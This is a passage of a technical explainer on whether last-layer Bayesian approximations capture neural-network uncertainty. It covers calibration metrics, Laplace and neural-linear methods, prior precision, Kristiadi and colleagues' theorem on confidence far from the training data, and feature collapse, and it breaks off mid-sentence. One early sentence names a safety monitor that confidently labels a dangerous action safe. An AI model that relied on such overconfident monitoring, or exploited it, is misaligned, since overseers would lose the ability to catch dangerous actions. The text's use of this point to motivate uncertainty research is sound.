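# Do last-layer Bayesian approximations capture the uncertainty that matters in large models?

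## Background: what a model's uncertainty is and how it is tested

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far to trust each output of a model. Bayesian methods do this by treating a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as only partly known. This takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Of the common shortcuts, the one that needs the least computation treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and the earlier ones as fixed. Researchers disagree about how much this shortcut loses, and two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reached opposite conclusions. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) argues that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson,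 van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) found no practical gain from treating the whole network's weights as uncertain.

A model can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse, which is one reason to estimate its uncertainty. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning with two possible answers per question. Fine-tuning a language model on a small Winogrande training set raised its accuracy from 51% to 76%, but its negative log-likelihood also rose, from 1.656 to 2.614. This measure is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer, and giving each option a probability of 50% would score 0.693. When the model answers correctly, it has given the correct option at least 50%, so the penalty is at most 0.693. Most of the total penalty after fine-tuning therefore comes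 from the 24% of questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that on those questions it typically gave the correct option a probability between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 54,000.

The model reported near-certainty for those wrong answers. An added uncertainty estimate is useful if it marks them as doubtful without also marking the right ones. The same applies to a monitor, a model that reads another system's actions and flags the dangerous ones, when it labels a dangerous action safe with near-certainty.

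Newer models are still overconfident. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its accuracy. Part of the overconfidence seems to come from models judging their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user had supplied them, and up to 60% when the answers were their own. Models with similar reported confidence can also differ widely in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several labs' flagship models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and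 Gemini-3.1-Pro reported mean confidences of 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but got 97.1% and 84.3% right, respectively.

Most of this work measures stated confidence, a number the model writes in its reply, whereas Bayesian methods compute their estimate from the weights.

### Features, weights and the posterior

Almost any modern network splits into two parts. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a vector of activations $\phi(x)$, its features. The final layer is linear: it multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a constant,

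$$z = W\phi(x) + b.$$

The raw scores $z$ are called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 features per image. A language model's final layer gives one score to each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. A reward model's final layer gives a single number that rates how good a reply is.

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. The Bayesian approach keeps many settings and weighs each by its plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights before any data, and multiplies it by how well each setting explains the training data $D$. The result is the posterior:

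$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

To answer a new question, the method averages the answers of all the settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. That average is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i).$$

The sum on the right is what people compute in practice, with $M$ settings drawn at random from the posterior.

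Suppose three draws of the weights give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, the same as if all three draws had given 0.6, but the two cases call for different responses. In the first, the data have not settled which weights are right, and more data could settle it. This is epistemic uncertainty. In the second, every plausible setting of the weights gives a probability close to even. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the outcome itself. A standard formula separates the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions (0.77 bits in the first case, 0.97 in the second) from the entropy of the averaged prediction (0.97 bits in both). The result, 0.20 bits in the first case and zero in the second, measures how much the draws differ and represents the epistemic part. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification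 for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the features, which matters for any method that holds the features fixed.

### Where to put the uncertainty

Nobody computes the full posterior of a large model. Even a Gaussian approximation needs a covariance between every pair of weights. For a billion weights that is $10^{18}$ entries, or about four exabytes of memory, and large language models have many billions of weights. The true posterior is also far from Gaussian, with many separate peaks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), the most faithful attempt to date on practical networks, sampled the posteriors of small networks almost exactly. This used 512 specialised processors, and one sample could take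 as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

In their experiments, the near-exact posterior detected unfamiliar inputs well, but its predictions held up surprisingly poorly when the data shifted. A closer approximation to the posterior is therefore not necessarily more useful, and a crude one is worth testing before anyone dismisses it.

The crudest approximation is the last-layer posterior, over $W$ alone. With $r$ features and one output, it needs an $r \times r$ matrix, which for ResNet50 has 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes. Another approximation, the one at the centre of the ICML dispute, covers all the weights and treats the network as linear in small changes to them. The form that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use to compare computational requirements needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For the 1.28 million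 training images of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that matrix would take up more than six terabytes.

Adapter posteriors lie between last-layer posteriors and posteriors over all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model with little compute. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it, and trains only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. An adapter posterior is a distribution over these small matrices in many layers, so the features can vary, but only in the directions that the low-rank changes allow. For most methods, Samplawski and colleagues draw ten samples from such a posterior and run the whole network once per sample, so each answer takes roughly ten times as much compute.

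Uncertainty can also be estimated with a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The estimate is how much the networks disagree. They may fit the training data equally well and still behave differently on other data, which is known as underspecification. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note work in which their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Five networks cost five times as much as one. For language models, researchers often train several adapters on one frozen base model instead, which avoids most of the cost but limits how much the ensemble members can differ.

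Each of these methods has to beat temperature scaling, which involves no posterior. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number $T$, chosen to fit held-out data. For example, logits of 4 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 0.98, and setting $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.88. The top answer never changes. The method takes little compute and works well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, a model can remain confidently wrong, because $T$ is fitted on familiar examples and is the same for every input.

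### Four jobs and their measures

People want at least four things from an uncertainty estimate, and a method can do one of them well and another badly.

The most obvious test of a model's uncertainty is calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. For example, if a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. ECE depends on the choice of bins. A worse weakness is that it can be zero even when the model's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, as would happen here if the model gave all ten answers at 0.6.

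It is harder to score well this way on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Because the loss has no upper limit, a model with 76% accuracy can have a worse NLL than one that always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5, if it is very confident when it is wrong.

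Someone who can check only a tenth of a model's answers needs the wrong answers to have higher uncertainty than the right ones, whatever the absolute numbers. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every wrong answer is paired with every right one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1.

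The test for flagging unfamiliar inputs uses the same calculation, but each pair contains one familiar and one unfamiliar input. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, for example, train on data about red wines and count how often a white wine receives more uncertainty than a red one. Wilson and colleagues leave out the familiar inputs that the network gets wrong, since a good method should be uncertain about those as well. A high score for flagging errors is weak evidence about how well a method flags unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa, because a badly phrased question on a well-covered topic may produce many errors without being unfamiliar.

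Uncertainty can also guide which data to collect. Active learning selects the unlabelled examples that are expected to improve the model most. Samplawski and colleagues start with ten labelled examples and add the ten most uncertain ones in each round. In a contextual bandit, an algorithm chooses an action based on the current situation and receives the reward for that action only. Performance is measured by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action. If the best action has a reward of 10 and the chosen one has a reward of 7, the regret for that round is 3. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues divide the total regret over all rounds by the regret of choosing at random. They use Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the action with the highest reward under that function, so an action with wide uncertainty has a chance of being tried.

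### Size and ranking

These measures respond to two different properties of an estimate. Size is how large the estimates are overall. Ranking is whether the inputs that deserve more uncertainty receive more. Five invented answers are enough to separate them:

| Answer | Outcome | Estimated chance of error | Same estimate, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.30 | 0.60 |
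| C | wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | right | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E | right | 0.05 | 0.10 |

There are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the higher estimate in every pair except one, where wrong answer C has a lower estimate than right answer B, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Doubling every estimate doesn't change which one is higher in any pair, so AUROC stays the same, but it does improve calibration. The original estimates average 0.22 and the true error rate is 0.40, so with all five answers in one bin the calibration error is 0.18. After doubling, the estimates average 0.44 and the calibration error falls to 0.04.

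A real model can be badly calibrated and still rank problems better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and then try to resolve them. Its average forecast over the 87 valid problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, about as bad as ECE gets in practice, yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and 7% of the rest. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, but the pattern is clear enough. Dividing every forecast by six would have made the average forecast almost exactly match the solve rate without changing the ranking.

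A model with the Winogrande model's 76% accuracy that assigned 76% confidence to every answer would have an NLL of 0.55, compared with the actual 2.614, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Most of the Winogrande model's penalty therefore comes from confidence that is too high overall, which a single correction applied to every answer could fix. A method that lowers NLL from 2.6 to 0.6 may add no information about individual questions. To show that it does, it must beat temperature scaling or improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

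Different tasks need different things from an uncertainty estimate. Picking the ten most uncertain examples for labelling requires only a ranking. Thompson sampling also depends on the size of the variances. If they are too small, the model never tries a good action whose reward it underestimates, and if they are too large, it keeps trying bad ones.

Doubling every uncertainty estimate preserves their order, but it can change the order of confidences derived from them. For a yes-or-no question, a common approximation computes the probability from a logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ by applying the logistic function to $\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. Wilson and colleagues use the many-class version. An input with $\mu = 3$ and $v = 4$ gets a confidence of 0.87, and one with $\mu = 1.8$ and $v = 0.1$ gets 0.85. If both variances double, the first confidence falls to 0.81 while the second stays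 at 0.85. Rescaling the variances can therefore change an AUROC computed from confidences.

In a Bayesian method, the size of the predicted uncertainty depends largely on the prior precision, the setting that controls how far weights may stray from their prior mean. In Wilson and colleagues' set-up, changing this precision multiplies every predicted variance by the same factor, and they choose that factor on 2,000 held-out examples before comparing log-likelihoods. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that their richer method never gives a smaller variance than the plain last-layer posterior. Experiments are needed to test whether any extra variance goes to the inputs that warrant it.

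## How a last-layer posterior produces uncertainty

When a network's features are fixed, its final layer is a linear model. For regression, that model's posterior has an exact formula, so we can predict which inputs will receive high uncertainty without running an experiment.

### The variance formula

Suppose the network has one output, and each target is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$:

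$$y_i = w^\top \phi(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The prior gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking the negative logarithm gives, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top\phi(x_i)\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

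This is the familiar squared-error loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Its mean is the $w$ that minimises the loss, and its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. If the features of the $n$ training inputs form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the covariance is

$$S = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

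The prediction for a new input is $w^\top\phi(x)$. Since $w$ is Gaussian, the prediction is too, and its variance is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x).$$

This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Adding $\sigma^2$, the aleatoric part, gives the variance of a new observation.

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the sum of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over the training examples, so each example adds precision in the direction of its own features. A new input gets a high variance if few training examples had features pointing the same way. It also gets a high variance if its feature vector is long, because doubling $\phi(x)$ quadruples $v(x)$.

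The training labels do not appear in $S$, so if $\sigma^2$ is fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie in feature space and not on how well the model fits their labels. For the same inputs, a hundred labels that agree produce the same variance as a hundred that contradict each other.

### An example with two features

Take unit noise and unit prior precision, so $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$. A hundred training inputs have features $(1,0)$ and one has features $(0,1)$. Then

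$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1/101 & 0\\ 0 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new input with features $(1,0)$ gets a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, and one with features $(0,1)$ gets 1/2. Both variances were 1 before any training data; a hundred examples reduced the first by 99%, and a single example reduced the second by half. An input with features $(1,1)$ gets the sum of the two variances, about 0.51. An unusual input that the network maps to $(1,0)$ also gets 1/101. This problem is called feature collapse, and the next section discusses it.

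With $r$ features, computing $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes about $nr^2$ multiplications and inverting the result takes about $r^3$. Both are done once, and each new input then takes about $r^2$ more. ResNet50 has 2,048 features, so each new image takes 4.2 million more multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to compute the features.

### Neural-linear models

A neural-linear model applies this formula to the features of a trained network. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example, used to tune settings such as learning rates when each trial means training a whole model. Bayesian optimisation fits a fast predictor to the results so far, then tries a setting whose predicted result is either good or very uncertain. The usual predictor was a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions whose computing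 time grows with the cube of the number of results. Snoek and colleagues instead trained a network with three hidden layers of about 50 units, removed its output layer and ran Bayesian linear regression on the features from the last hidden layer, so the matrix to invert stays at about 50 by 50 however many results come in.

With ReLU features, the model produced extremely large uncertainties, and the search spent too many trials exploring. Tanh features gave realistic variances. The difference arises because $v(x)$ grows quadratically with feature length. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its output has no upper limit, while tanh stays between −1 and 1.

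Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, used neural-linear models for Thompson sampling in contextual bandits. They ran a separate regression for each action and updated it after every observation. They retrained the network only at intervals and recomputed all the features each time. They also treated the noise variance as unknown, so in their version more scattered rewards do widen the posterior.

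Their comparison includes the same network without a posterior, always taking the action with the highest predicted reward. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random:

| Dataset | Network alone | Neural-linear | Bayesian regression on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Statlog | 2.9 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Covertype | 27.7 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| Financial | 12.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
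| Jester | 69.9 | 75.4 | 61.9 |

The posterior improved results on three datasets and worsened them on two. Across all the problems, the neural-linear model had a mean rank of 22.0, against 28.7 for the network alone and 39.8 for a method that fits a separate Gaussian to every weight in the network. Riquelme and colleagues think methods like the last one struggle because they learn features and uncertainty together and must act before either has settled, whereas the regression is exact at every step. They called the neural-linear approach "robust and easy-to-tune". Regression on the raw inputs, without a network, had an even better mean rank of 13.9, so an exact posterior seems to have mattered more than learned features on these small problems. The section on whole-network uncertainty covers bandit results from 2026.

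### Last-layer Laplace for classifiers

A classifier passes its logits through a softmax, so the posterior over its last layer is no longer exactly Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian by expanding the training loss to second order around the trained weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only a constant and a quadratic term remain. A quadratic loss corresponds to a Gaussian posterior, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, or Hessian.

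For two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that the trained classifier gives to the positive class on training example $i$. The curvature matrix of the last layer is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \lambda I.$$

This is the regression formula with $1/\sigma^2$ replaced by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 when the classifier assigns both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it assigns one class a probability of 0.99. Examples that the classifier predicts with high confidence therefore add little precision.

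The effect is large in the two-feature example. Suppose all 101 training examples are positive and $\lambda$ is still 1. The trained weights are then 3.36 and 0.40, which give the positive class a probability of 0.966 at $(1,0)$ and 0.599 at $(0,1)$. The curvatures are 4.25 and 1.24, so the variances are 0.24 and 0.81. The second variance is about three and a half times the first, compared with fifty times in the regression.

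The last step turns a logit's mean and variance into a probability, using the approximation $\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ from the previous section. It lowers the two probabilities slightly, to 0.961 and 0.587. The sign of the mean stays the same, so the predicted class does too. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves this for two-class networks in general. A last-layer posterior used this way doesn't change accuracy, so its only possible benefit is better confidence estimates.

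With $k$ classes, the last layer has $rk$ weights. For ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full covariance of these weights would have 4.2 trillion entries and take about 17 terabytes. Kristiadi and colleagues approximate it as the Kronecker product of a $k \times k$ matrix and an $r \times r$ matrix, which together have 5.2 million entries. The approximation assumes that the pattern of uncertainty across features is the same for every class, apart from its scale.

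Fitting this posterior on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, took 23 seconds. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network. A Kronecker-factored posterior over all the layers took 78 seconds to fit and 151 to predict, because prediction reruns the network for every sample of the weights.

The last-layer version also involves fewer approximations. For a whole network, people usually replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix (the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix) and treat the network's output as linear in its weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that for the last layer the two matrices are identical and the output is exactly linear in the weights. Their software library applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer by default.

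Gillis and Trappenberg identify two limitations of last-layer Laplace. It assumes a posterior with a single peak, and it ignores uncertainty about the features. The first limitation follows largely from the second, because the many peaks of a full network's posterior come from the earlier layers. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the softmax loss has only one minimum, so the last layer's posterior has a single peak.

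### Choosing the prior precision

Outside the set-up of Wilson and colleagues, changing the prior precision $\lambda$ can scale some variances more than others. In the formula for $S$, $\lambda$ is added to the precision from the data, so it has the most effect where data are scarce. In the regression example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowers the variance at $(1,0)$ from 0.0099 to 0.0091 and the variance at $(0,1)$ from 0.50 to 0.09.

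Changing $\lambda$ can also change how inputs rank by variance. When $\lambda$ is 1, an input with features $(5,0)$ has a variance of 25/101, or about 0.25, which is about half the variance at $(0,1)$. When $\lambda$ is 10, its variance is 0.23, more than twice the 0.09 at $(0,1)$.

One way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Kristiadi and colleagues object that held-out data resemble the training data and so give little guidance about inputs far from both. They added images of random noise and looked for a value that gave low loss on the held-out data and near-uniform predictions on the noise. How well this works depends on how well the noise represents the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

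The alternative is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the training labels when averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. For a Laplace approximation with $P$ uncertain weights, trained values $\hat w$ and data curvature $C$, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(D\mid\hat w) - \tfrac12\log\lvert C+\lambda I\rvert + \tfrac{P}{2}\log\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2.$$

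The last term falls as $\lambda$ grows, and falls faster when the trained weights are large. The two middle terms together penalise a prior much wider than the posterior. Choosing $\lambda$ to balance these terms requires no held-out data, and Daxberger and colleagues consider this the more principled approach.

Choosing the prior precision by empirical Bayes has a flaw in ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes both $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$ and the determinant in the Laplace evidence, so it can change the selected precision. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) derives the selected precision for a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$. When data are plentiful, it is close to $1/(a^2+c^2)$.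 The networks with $a = c = 1$ and with $a = 10$, $c = 0.1$ make identical predictions, but their selected precisions are about 0.5 and 0.01, a factor of fifty apart.

Rescaling a network's features can change a last-layer posterior's uncertainty even when the network's function stays the same. If the second feature in the regression example is made ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller, the lone training example moves to $(0,10)$ and the variance there rises from 0.50 to 100/101, or 0.99. Changing $\lambda$ cannot fully correct this, because it applies to both features and only the second was rescaled. Pal and Rai study a version of this problem in posteriors that also cover the hidden layers. They rescale every hidden unit until its incoming and outgoing weights are in a fixed ratio, and only then fit the posterior. Networks that differ only by such rescalings then get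 the same uncertainty. They also report better uncertainty estimates than the standard method gives.

Some current work sets the overall size of the uncertainty from held-out data rather than from the posterior. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses last-layer variance inside conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals from errors on held-out calibration examples. The method divides each calibration error by a predicted standard deviation and finds the value $q$ that about 90% of these ratios stay below. Each new prediction then gets an interval of $q$ predicted standard deviations on either side. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true value on average, however poor the predicted standard deviations are.

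The last-layer variance $v(x)$ affects only how interval width varies across inputs. Kim and colleagues use a standard deviation of $\sqrt{h^2(x) + v(x)}$, where $h^2(x)$ is the noise variance the network predicts. With unit noise in the two-feature example, the interval at $(0,1)$ is 22% wider than the one at $(1,0)$. On real regression datasets, Kim and colleagues found coverage close to the 90% target and modestly more efficient intervals than the same method without $v(x)$. The gain shrinks as data accumulate because $v(x)$ goes to zero.

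Other recent papers also extend last-layer Laplace or restrict it further. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) fits a posterior to each member of an ensemble and combines it with the variation between members, which captures some uncertainty about the features. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) applies last-layer Laplace to a network that estimates the ability of language models and the difficulty of benchmark questions. It fits separate posteriors for ability and for the questions' parameters, holding the other fixed each time.

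### Training the features and the posterior together

All the methods so far train the network in the usual way and fit the posterior afterwards. Another option is to train the features to maximise the marginal likelihood. Snoek and colleagues tried both and got similar results, so they kept the faster method. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) presents an efficient way to train on the exact marginal likelihood. In a simulation, a model trained this way gave test data a higher likelihood than regression on fixed features or a network with a Gaussian over all its weights.

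Training a network to maximize the marginal likelihood is hard to scale because this objective does not split into one term per example, so small batches give biased gradients. With this objective, a flexible network can also learn features that make the last-layer posterior far too narrow.

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace the marginal likelihood with a lower bound that does split into one term per example. For regression with one output, the training objective to maximise is

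$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\mathcal{N}\!\left(y_i \mid \bar w^\top\phi(x_i), \sigma^2\right) - \frac{\phi(x_i)^\top S\,\phi(x_i)}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

plus the usual penalties on the feature weights and the noise variance. Here $q$ is the learned Gaussian posterior with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and $p$ is the prior. Gradient descent adjusts $\bar w$, $S$ and the features at the same time. The first term rewards an accurate fit. The second penalises variance at the training inputs, which pushes $S$ towards zero. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and keeps $S$ from vanishing.

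With fixed features, the $S$ that maximises this objective is exactly the one in the variance formula. Joint training therefore changes the features but not how uncertainty depends on them. For softmax classifiers the bound is looser, so the result is an approximation even with fixed features.

Harrison and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines across a range of tasks. They did not find an over-narrow posterior in their experiments, which they attribute to the randomness of training on small batches, but one could still appear in other settings. Their method can also be run on frozen features or combined with a posterior over the earlier layers. The combined version is no longer only a last-layer method.

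| Method | Training of the features | Source of the posterior | Works on a finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | Ordinary | Exact formula | Yes |
| Last-layer Laplace | Ordinary | Curvature at the trained weights | Yes |
| Variational last layer, frozen features | Ordinary | Gradient descent on the bound | Yes |
| Variational last layer, joint training | On the bound | Gradient descent on the bound | No |
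| Fiedler and Lucia | On the marginal likelihood | Exact formula | No |

Every method in the table ends with one set of features and treats it as known.

### Confidence far from the data

The best-known theoretical argument for last-layer posteriors is a theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues about how a two-class ReLU network behaves on an input $\delta x$ as the number $\delta$ grows.

1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, plus a constant, within each. For a large enough $\delta$, the input $\delta x$ stays in one region for good. Its features there are $\phi(\delta x) = \delta Ux + c$, for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $c$.
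2. The logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it grows in proportion to $\delta$ and the confidence of the ordinary classifier approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because a growing logit divided by a constant still grows.
3. Under a Gaussian over the last layer with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$. Both grow in proportion to $\delta$.
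4. The confidence depends on $\lvert\mu^\top\phi\rvert/\sqrt{1+\pi\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi/8}$. As $\delta$ grows, it cancels from the top and bottom, and the ratio approaches a constant.
5. The top is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert Ux\rVert$ in the limit, and the bottom is at least $\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}\,\lVert Ux\rVert$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The length $\lVert Ux\rVert$ cancels too.

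The limiting confidence is therefore at most

$$\mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

which is below 1 and does not depend on the input. The growth of ReLU features that made Snoek and colleagues' search explore too much is what keeps the confidence bounded here.

How much this helps depends on the numbers. The classifier version of the two-feature example gives these confidences as the features grow:

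| Features | Ordinary classifier | With last-layer posterior |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| (0, 10) | 0.982 | 0.669 |
| (0, 1000) | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| (1, 0) | 0.966 | 0.961 |
| (10, 0) | 1.00000 | 0.99997 |
| (1000, 0) | 1.00000 | 0.99998 |

The posterior limits confidence to about two thirds in the direction with one training example, and to 0.99998 in the direction with a hundred, which is too high to be a useful limit. Confidence still rises with distance in both directions. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this holds in general for networks without constant terms, once the input has reached its final region.

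The proof works for any Gaussian with a positive-definite covariance, even one unrelated to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Confidence also stayed bounded far from the training data, but the predictions near the data lacked structure. So the theorem is not evidence that a particular posterior puts its uncertainty in the right places.

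Their experiments with ten-class networks, which the proof does not cover, gave mixed results. The far-away inputs were images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 2,000, and the unfamiliar but realistic inputs came from other image collections. The scores are AUROCs for telling these from familiar images:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace (Kronecker) |
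|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.922 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Scaled noise | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Letters (EMNIST) | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.896 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer posterior separated scaled noise perfectly but improved on the plain network by less than 0.01 for real photographs. The noise result is less impressive than it looks, because Kristiadi and colleagues had used random noise to choose the prior precision. On handwritten digits, the posterior failed on scaled noise, assigning it an average confidence of 99.9%. They suggest that the posterior's variances were too small there, which would put the limit close to 1, as in the $(1,0)$ direction above.

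A posterior that lowers confidence far from the training data can also lower it on familiar inputs. In a two-class version of the digits task, the posterior reduced average confidence from 100% to 67.5% on scaled noise and from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test digits, where it changed none of the answers.

The theorem is of little use for language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up, and their normalisation layers keep the features bounded.

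It also does not guarantee that a model will have low confidence in wrong answers near its training data. The errors in the previous section that the model made with near certainty on Winogrande are closer to this kind, because they occurred on ordinary questions from the benchmark it was fine-tuned on. In the two-feature example, the classifier gives a negative input with features $(1,0)$ the wrong label with a confidence of 0.961, the same confidence it has in the positive inputs it labels correctly.

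## What fixed features cannot express

A last-layer posterior treats the features as known, and the main objection to it starts there. The argument has four steps:

1. The variance depends on an input only through its features.
2. Training keeps the differences between inputs that help on the training data and may discard the rest.
3. An unfamiliar input can therefore get the same features as familiar ones.
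4. It then gets their low variance too.

Suppose that in the two-feature regression example the first feature detects stripes and the second detects spots. The hundred training inputs at $(1,0)$ are photographs of zebras, and the one at $(0,1)$ is a photograph of a leopard. A striped deckchair is nothing like the training data, but it also maps to $(1,0)$. Its variance is therefore 1/101, about a fiftieth of the leopard's 1/2, even though the leopard is in the training set.

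Step 1 holds exactly, for every last-layer posterior. If two inputs share their features, each setting of the final weights gives them the same output, and averaging over settings cannot separate them. No prior precision or noise variance changes this. The richer method of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues has the same limit. Its variance is

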